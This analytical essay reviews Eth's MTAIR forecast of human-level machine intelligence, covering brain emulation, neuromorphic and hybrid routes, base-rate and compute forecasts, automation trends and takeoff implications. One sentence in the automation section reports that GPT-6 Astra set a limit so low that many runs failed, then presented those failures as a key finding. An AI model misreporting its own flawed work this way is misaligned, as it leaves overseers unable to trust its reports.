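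By Eth's definition, a language model working with Lean is a hybrid, because people deliberately designed Lean's rules of logic. But these systems fit the model's assumptions poorly. The symbolic part already existed, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013. Lean's purpose was to spare mathematicians from checking proofs by hand. It also helps developers use more compute, because a system can try thousands of ideas and keep those that pass Lean's checks. Believing the bitter lesson is therefore a reason for optimism about this kind of hybrid, whereas the model treats it as a reason for pessimism.

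Hybrid systems also depend on scaling, because most of their ability comes from the language model. Treating them as a separate route therefore counts much of the same progress twice. They also work best where a program can check the answer, which is seldom possible for a manager's decisions.

### Learning from cognitive science

The cognitive-science approach would use findings about how people think and develop, probably together with deep learning. MTAIR models the software for this approach in as little detail as it does for hybrids. Success becomes more likely if marginal improvements are easy, and especially if the brain seems to have a simple design whose main features engineers could copy.

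A commenter disliked this route's name because cognitive science mostly studies what adult minds do. In machine learning, the program that trains a network is usually far simpler than the network it produces. If the brain is similar, studying adult thought is like taking apart a finished image classifier to find the short program that trained it. The commenter preferred the name "brain algorithms", though researchers such as Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker, who think much more of the mind's structure is innate, would not accept that the brain is similar in this way. Which view is right determines which research would move this route forward.

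### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means running a detailed model of a particular person's brain on a computer. Eth groups it with the simulation of a generic human brain. To count as HLMI, the emulation has to behave like a capable human, but it doesn't have to act exactly like the person scanned. Eth compares this to simulating realistic weather, which is much easier than predicting next week's weather.

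Brain emulation starts with scanning technology, which researchers need both to observe how the parts of a living brain work and to record the structure of the brain they want to copy. Advances in neuroscience follow after a lag because physical experiments take time. Researchers can then turn the scan into a working model and connect it to a virtual or robotic body. The project must also overcome legal and social barriers, because many people find the idea disturbing or ethically fraught and may not want to fund it.

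The hardware requirement depends on how finely the model must represent the brain. Modeling neurons that send spikes to one another might be enough, or the model might have to track chemical concentrations inside small compartments. Eth assumes that the more calculation a brain performs, the finer the scale on which it does so. Even then, brain-compute is only a lower bound, for the same reason that simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than the calculator performs.

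The length of the lag depends largely on how many side channels the brain has, meaning ways its parts affect one another besides their main inputs and outputs. Those who expect many argue that evolution uses whatever is available, however messy. Others reply that a brain processes signals, so natural selection should favour parts that behave cleanly and reliably. If there are many side channels, finding them could take a long time, and researchers may need to understand the whole brain before they can tell whether a simulated part works.

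*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares brain emulation with neuromorphic AI and with AI built from scratch. It treats the brain as messy, listing about 200 uncommon neuromodulators besides some 10 common neurotransmitters, as well as local electric fields and chemicals that diffuse between cells. It concludes that emulation probably requires nanoscale neural probes that could record activity inside the cells of a living brain, because electron microscopes destroy the tissue, MRI is too coarse, and existing single-cell methods cover too few neurons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had proposed doing without such probes by combining automated microscopy with laboratory experiments on neurons. The 2021 model leaves the question open.

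*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the question of which biological details matter as central and still unresolved. It reports progress on expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and which keeps chemical labels that electron microscopy loses. The technique may provide some of what Eth wanted from probes, but only from dead tissue.

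The mapping of brains has advanced much further than the recording of their activity:

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | Complete, in about ten datasets | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch most spikes |
| Fruit fly | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
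| Mouse | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, roughly 1% |
| Human | About a cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | Tiny areas in clinical patients |

The mouse map would have surprised Francis Crick, who in 1979 gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of the impossible (Princeton University, 2025). The largest complete map by number of neurons is of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (2026) by Januszewski and Jain. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

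Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's.

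Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating smaller brains. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Researchers lack the data to set a model's parameters, especially wiring and activity data from the same animal. Janelia Research Campus' *Fish Fire&Wire* project has now combined wiring and activity data for a young zebrafish.

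It is also hard to tell whether an emulation works. In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed it moving in a virtual world. Two weeks later, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a simulated worm's brain to the same kind of fly body. After training by trial and error, that body walked too. A simulated fly's walking is therefore weak evidence that the fly's own wiring produces the movement. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted that the company had not made a full copy, and Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, called for clear standards of success.

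Asterisk describes an early worm simulation whose makers used machine learning to choose values for each neuron until the worm responded properly to a poke. This is a problem for Eth's definition, which requires only humanlike behaviour. A system could meet it mainly through training, with little contribution from the brain map, and would then belong on the deep learning route.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that full brain emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human one is probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. It is therefore unlikely to be the first route to succeed unless the others stall or its funding grows enormously.

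### Borrowing from the brain without copying it

Neuromorphic AGI would use low-level brain processes, such as realistic neurons, without reproducing the layout of a human brain. Whether it arrives on the way to brain emulation depends on how much the brain's design can be changed and still work well. If the brain is so intricate that almost any large change makes it worse, researchers can't build something different from parts they only half understand, so neuromorphic AGI is not on the path to emulation.

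If the brain is more forgiving, the neuroscience for neuromorphic AGI arrives before the neuroscience for emulation, but not before the scanning technology. If, hypothetically, the scanners arrived in 2045 and the neuroscience for emulation in 2060, the neuroscience for neuromorphic AGI would arrive between those years.

The model assumes that whole brain emulation and neuromorphic AGI need the same scanners, which seems to conflict with Eth's 2017 paper. Eth argued that neuromorphic AGI requires a better conceptual understanding of the brain but less detail, so it could probably be built without nanoscale probes. If so, it could arrive before 2045 in this example, earlier than the model predicts. The order in which the two arrive matters because Eth, following Bostrom, considers neuromorphic AGI the least safe of the paper's three routes. Such a system would be so messy that its values would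 be hard to shape, and it might lack an emulated person's compassion.

### Methods nobody has listed

Eth uses a base rate to estimate the chance that a method not on the list will emerge. AI research arguably began in 1956 and had produced about six plausible routes to HLMI by 2021. Six in 65 years is about a 9% chance of a new method each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one new method is 38% within five years and 62% within ten.

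The division is correct, but its inputs are uncertain. Eth expects other ways of counting to differ by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of about 5% to 18%. Even if six is the correct count, such a small sample is consistent with a steady rate of anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The starting date is also questionable, since work on artificial neurons began in the 1940s.

It is also unclear what counts as a new paradigm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company working on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. This work could be called a new paradigm or deep learning with the usual improvements.

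The model also requires an estimate of the chance that a new method leads to HLMI. Eth suggests using the average chance for the other routes, perhaps with a delay of about 20 years while the method scales up. With that delay, a method invented in 2022 could not produce HLMI before 2042, so this route would hardly affect the chance of HLMI at early dates.

### Training a network on brain activity

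One commenter proposed "brain imitation learning", the writer Gwern's name for a method that falls between the routes. Researchers would record human brain activity, train a deep network to predict it, and then train the network further on useful tasks. The commenter compared this to distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one much more cheaply than it could learn alone. If training HLMI costs billions of dollars, a 10% reduction would save hundreds of millions.

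Eth first replied that "other methods" already covered the idea, but he called this a cop-out and conceded that the model handles intermediate approaches badly. Brain imitation learning would need the hardware used for deep learning and some of the recording technology used for emulation, but not a map of every synapse, so the date estimated for either route would not fit it.

A project close to the first half of the proposal is now starting. To model the brain, Stanford researchers plan to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about how much such models will explain.

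The data is a limited test of brain imitation learning. All 14,000 hours amount to about 19 months, less than a tenth of one childhood. The comparison with distillation is also loose, because a student network is normally trained on its teacher's exact outputs. Much of the Stanford data will come from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen and flow and can't resolve individual neurons.

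## Base rates, trends and what the rest of the model does with the answer

Only one of the model's three forecasts is based on the seven routes. The other two, one from base rates and one from trends, do not consider how HLMI might be built.

### A forecast from base rates

Eth adapted the base-rate method from Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how many researchers worked on AI and how much compute they used, and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet. The method estimates when such a person should expect AGI.

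The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly, so Davidson starts from a much lower chance, based on comparable developments.

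Eth makes two such comparisons, the first with ambitious science and engineering projects. As an illustration, Eth lists nuclear energy (about 8 years of serious pursuit), the internet (about 30) and a cure for cancer (about 50, without success). Two successes in 88 project-years is a success rate of about 2.3% a year.

The other comparison is with events that transformed work and civilisation, of which Eth counts only the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. A rate per year would mean little here, since most of human history came before farming, so Eth counts doublings of the world economy. There were perhaps 2 to 10 before the Agricultural Revolution, depending on when one starts counting, and about 8 more before the Industrial Revolution. Taking 6 for the uncertain figure, that is two events in 14 doublings, or 14% per doubling. At 3% growth the economy doubles every 23 years or so,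 and Eth converts the rate to roughly 0.7% a year. (Simple division gives 0.6%, but the difference barely affects the results.)

Each year of failure is also a sign that the problem is hard, so the chance should fall over time. Eth uses the rule

P = 1/(Y + m)

where P is the chance of HLMI in a given year, Y is how many years people have pursued it without success, and m reflects how hard it looked at the start. To find m, multiply together the chances of failure in each of the first n years. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

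chance of no HLMI after n years = m/(m + n)

This is one half when n equals m. Eth wants even odds of success within the wait that the base rate implies, so m equals that wait, which is 44 years (1/2.3%) for science projects and 143 years (1/0.7%) for economic transformations. The count of failed years starts in 1956 for science projects and in about 1840, when the Industrial Revolution ended, for economic transformations.

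| | Science projects | Economic transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Y in 2022 | 66 | 182 |
| m | 44 | 143 |
| Chance of HLMI in 2022 | 1/110 = 0.91% | 1/325 = 0.31% |
| Chance of HLMI in 2027, if none before | 1/115 = 0.87% | 1/330 = 0.30% |
| Chance by the end of 2050, from the start of 2022 | 21% | 8% |
| Chance by the end of 2050, from the start of 2027 | 17% | 7% |
| Even odds reached, from the start of 2022 | 2130 | 2345 |

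The list of science projects is debatable, but changing it has only a small effect on the chance of success by 2050, because the 66 years of failure since 1956 already make up much of Y + m. Leaving out cancer more than doubles the base rate, to 5.3%, but raises the chance only from 21% to 26%. Adding a fourth project that had failed for 70 years nearly halves the base rate and lowers the chance to 17%.

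Eth's science projects imply a 1/45 chance of AGI in the first year, but Davidson thought anything above 1/50 was hard to justify and preferred about 1/300. Davidson's preferred figure gives a 4% chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036, compared with 13% for Eth's example. After allowing for other ways of counting trials, Davidson settled on about 8%, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%.

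### Counting compute instead of years

The rule does not account for how good AI has become. Five years without HLMI lower the chance of HLMI by 2050 from 21% to 17%, whether AI progressed rapidly or stagnated during that time.

Davidson acknowledged this weakness. In 2021 the omission seemed to make the near-term chances too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. By late 2026, when AI systems could do many hours of skilled work, it more plausibly made those chances too low. Davidson also intended the result as a prior to be updated with other evidence. Eth's model instead weights it alongside the other forecasts, which pulls the final answer towards an estimate that was deliberately made without most of what people know about AI.

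Eth's alternative counts doublings of compute instead of years, for users who think hardware is the main driver of better algorithms. The chance of HLMI in the next doubling is 1/(C + n), where C is the number of doublings so far and n has the same role as m. On Davidson's assumptions, compute for the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020. The total up to Grok 4 is about 70.

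If one doubling of compute counts as a year of work on an ordinary science project, n is 44 and the chance per doubling is 1/114, or 0.9%. Fivefold annual growth in compute means 2.3 doublings a year, so the yearly chance is about 2%, more than twice that of the calendar version. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the yearly chance would drop to 0.4%.

For economic transformations, Eth replaces doublings of the world economy with doublings of compute. Eth concedes that this may seem absurd, since compute has grown so much faster than the economy, but argues that each transition depends on growth in its main input. That input was arguably the number of people for farming and the size of the economy for industry, and it could be compute for HLMI.

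With n at 7 (one event per seven doublings), the chance of HLMI per doubling is 1/77. At the recent growth rate, that is about 3% a year, ten times the calendar figure. But the same assumptions imply that HLMI had only a 7/77 chance, or 9%, of not arriving in the 70 doublings so far. Davidson gives less weight to versions that make the absence of HLMI so far surprising. Eth's post describes no such adjustment, which makes the compute version of this comparison hard to trust.

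The compute version therefore addresses only part of the objection. It accounts for faster growth in the inputs to AI but not for the results. A doubling of compute that yielded nothing useful would count as much as one that let AI systems work unaided for a day.

### Extrapolating automation and AI research

The third forecast does use results. In one form, HLMI arrives when the extrapolated level of automation reaches 100%. Eth thinks this suits people who expect HLMI to arrive piecemeal, as many specialised systems that each automate particular tasks.

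The answer depends on whether automation is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady. Suppose machines do 20% of the relevant tasks today. If that share rises by two percentage points a year, it reaches 100% in 40 years. If the share of tasks not yet automated halves every decade, machines do 95% of tasks in 40 years and 99% in 63, but never 100%. HLMI requires only "almost all" tasks, so a user who expects a slowdown has to choose a percentage that counts as "almost all" before the method can give a date.

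The other form extrapolates progress in AI subfields, and HLMI arrives when enough of them reach human level. People disagree about how many are enough. Suppose five subfields are on course to reach human level in 2028, 2030, 2034, 2041 and 2070. HLMI arrives in 2070 if all five are required, but in 2034 if the median date is used.

Eth sees two problems with requiring every subfield to reach human level. Researchers in one subfield may be more conservative than the rest, and their estimate would then set the overall date. A subfield may also depend on advances elsewhere, in which case its slow progress so far is a poor guide to its future. Using the median avoids both problems, but human-level skill in half the subfields isn't HLMI unless it carries over to the rest. Since HLMI means almost all tasks, a threshold well above half seems better, though not one so strict that one slow subfield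 determines the date.

Recent progress looks fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI finds that its top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Other models improved by only 6 points a year. The top score rose from about 137 in September 2024 to about 162 in June 2026. Extrapolating the older, slower trend would have given only 147, a shortfall of about two and a half years of progress at that rate.

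Progress is also uneven across domains, though the gaps are modest. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software engineering version. If both versions rise at the overall rate, that six-point gap equals about five months of progress.

Turning such a trend into a date is harder, because nobody knows what score would correspond to HLMI. Whether progress is speeding up also depends on the scale. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon when it tests for acceleration, because this turns exponential growth into roughly a straight line. A user of Eth's model could therefore enter the same measurements as "speeding up" on the original scale or "constant" on the logarithmic one.

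Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work come closer to measuring automation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six leading models on regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standards that apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

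Work that meets 65% of a task's requirements still fails, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. The next generation of models still fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

The share of tasks that AI completes can stay near zero during years of steady improvement and then rise quickly. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a system meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, it almost never completes the task. At 95%, it does so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Extrapolating from the flat period therefore gives a date for automation that is much too late.

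In an early sign of such crossings, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes the average score a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

### Weighting the three forecasts

Eth's post calls the weighted combination of the three forecasts linear, but also describes the Monte Carlo simulation as choosing a method by a dice roll. That suggests each run uses a single forecast, and the weights determine how often each forecast is used.

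Choosing between the methods is better than averaging their dates because it keeps both possibilities. If the inside view pointed to 2032 and the base rate to 2130, an equal average would be 2081, a date that neither method singles out. Choosing also makes the effect of the weights easy to calculate. Suppose the inside view gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2050, the trends 70%, and the base rate for science projects 21%. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the combined chance is 63%. Without the base rate, and with the other two weights in the same proportion, it would be 77%.

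The weights are supposed to be based on past technologies, but these offer only limited guidance. Trend extrapolation suits technologies that improve steadily and measurably, but nobody can say in advance whether HLMI is one of them. The three forecasts also overlap, since all of them can depend on the same estimate of future compute.

### Would we already see disruption?

The model's optional correction against very early dates relies on the argument that AI would be disrupting the world more if HLMI were close. Eth considers this argument weaker when a discontinuity in AI research is likely, since HLMI could then arrive with little warning.

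The argument works like the other updates in the model. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving within five years. If the disruption seen so far is half as likely when HLMI is that close as when it isn't, the chance falls to 25%. If HLMI could arrive without much disruption beforehand, the level seen so far is about equally likely in either case, and the chance hardly changes.

By 2026, some employment data showed disruption, mostly among young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed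 occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total headcount.

These findings weaken the case for a correction but don't eliminate it. Someone who expects mass unemployment before HLMI can still point out that it hasn't happened. But employers usually find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss staff, so disruption would probably begin with entry-level hiring. Neither comparison proves that AI is the cause, since exposed occupations may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

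The premise is also uncertain. Tests at Epoch AI suggest that a system can be close to doing a job and still replace nobody, because a person must check everything it produces. If so, disruption would be a late sign of progress towards HLMI. The correction may also count the same evidence twice, because the forecast that extrapolates automation trends already predicts later HLMI when automation is slow.

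### What the date changes

Later parts of MTAIR use the arrival date of HLMI to estimate how much time remains for safety research. For example, a 15-year research programme that started in 2027 would have an 88% chance of finishing before HLMI according to the base rate for science projects, but less than a 50% chance according to a forecast with even odds of HLMI by 2032.

The date also affects how suddenly HLMI might appear. The next post in the sequence, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, treats an early date as evidence that few breakthroughs remain. If the breakthroughs are similar in size, the last one is a bigger step when there are fewer of them, so AI could jump from well below the human level to HLMI.

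The post provisionally counts three major paradigms in the history of AI and perhaps 30 decent-sized breakthroughs, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models. "Few" remaining means at most two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs, while a "huge number" means more than ten paradigms and 100 breakthroughs. Thirty breakthroughs in 65 years is about one every two years. At that pace, nine more would take about 20 years and 100 more over two centuries, so an HLMI date within a decade or so fits "few".

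An early date makes a jump more likely, and a likely jump weakens the disruption argument against early dates. The model can't represent this feedback in full because its arrows can't form a loop.

What happens after HLMI depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development enough to cause an intelligence explosion. If it doesn't, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* estimates economic growth from the same two revolutions that Eth uses for the date. Past transitions alone would suggest that the economy would double every few days or weeks, instead of every 23 years. The conclusions that a transition is very unlikely in any given year and that its consequences would be enormous are therefore both based on just two events.

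### What the kind changes

The kind of HLMI also affects how likely sudden jumps are. Whole brain emulation is the clearest example of what *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls "missing gears", where a system does little until the last part is in place. A project 99% of the way to an emulation would presumably have far less than 99% of its abilities. Deep learning probably needs fewer breakthroughs than emulation, so each one is a larger share of what remains, but its partial successes are already useful.

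It also matters whether hardware or software is ready last. If hardware is last, a jump can happen only if a system with almost enough compute is much weaker than one with enough. The steady rise of the Capabilities Index gives little sign of this for deep learning so far. If software is last, there may be far more hardware than one HLMI needs. Developers could then run many copies of the HLMI or speed it up, and move well beyond the human level soon after the first success.

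A jump in capability would tend to concentrate HLMI in one project, because the first to make the jump would be ahead of the others. Even without a jump, high fixed costs could keep the number of competitors small. HLMI would be more widely distributed if developers could easily transfer improvements from one system to another. Both the costs and the ease of transfer depend on the kind of HLMI. In deep learning, the leaders have been close. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, a gap of less than two months at the recent rate of progress.

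Well-known forecasters disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a jump to HLMI, or a few dominant systems. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both expect an explosion. Yudkowsky also expects a jump and a few dominant systems, while Christiano expects continuous progress and many comparable systems. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither a jump nor an explosion, but he thinks the economy would double every few weeks or months.

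The kind of HLMI also determines which safety agendas are needed. For example, research on how training shapes a neural network's goals would presumably help little with making an emulated person safe, because that person's values would come largely from the scanned brain.

But only the inside view produces a kind of HLMI as well as a date. Base rates and trends don't indicate how HLMI came about, and Eth asks readers for suggestions on how to fill this gap. With the weights used above, half of all simulation runs would reach the later modules with no kind of HLMI specified.

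One remedy would be to take the kind of HLMI from inside-view runs with a similar date. If a base-rate run put HLMI in 2090, the model could use the routes that succeed around 2090 in the inside view. But that sample might be small and unusual. If deep learning nearly always succeeds by 2050 in the inside view, the few later runs would mostly be ones where it had failed, and slow routes such as emulation would dominate. Using those runs would assume that deep learning had failed, which the base rate doesn't imply.
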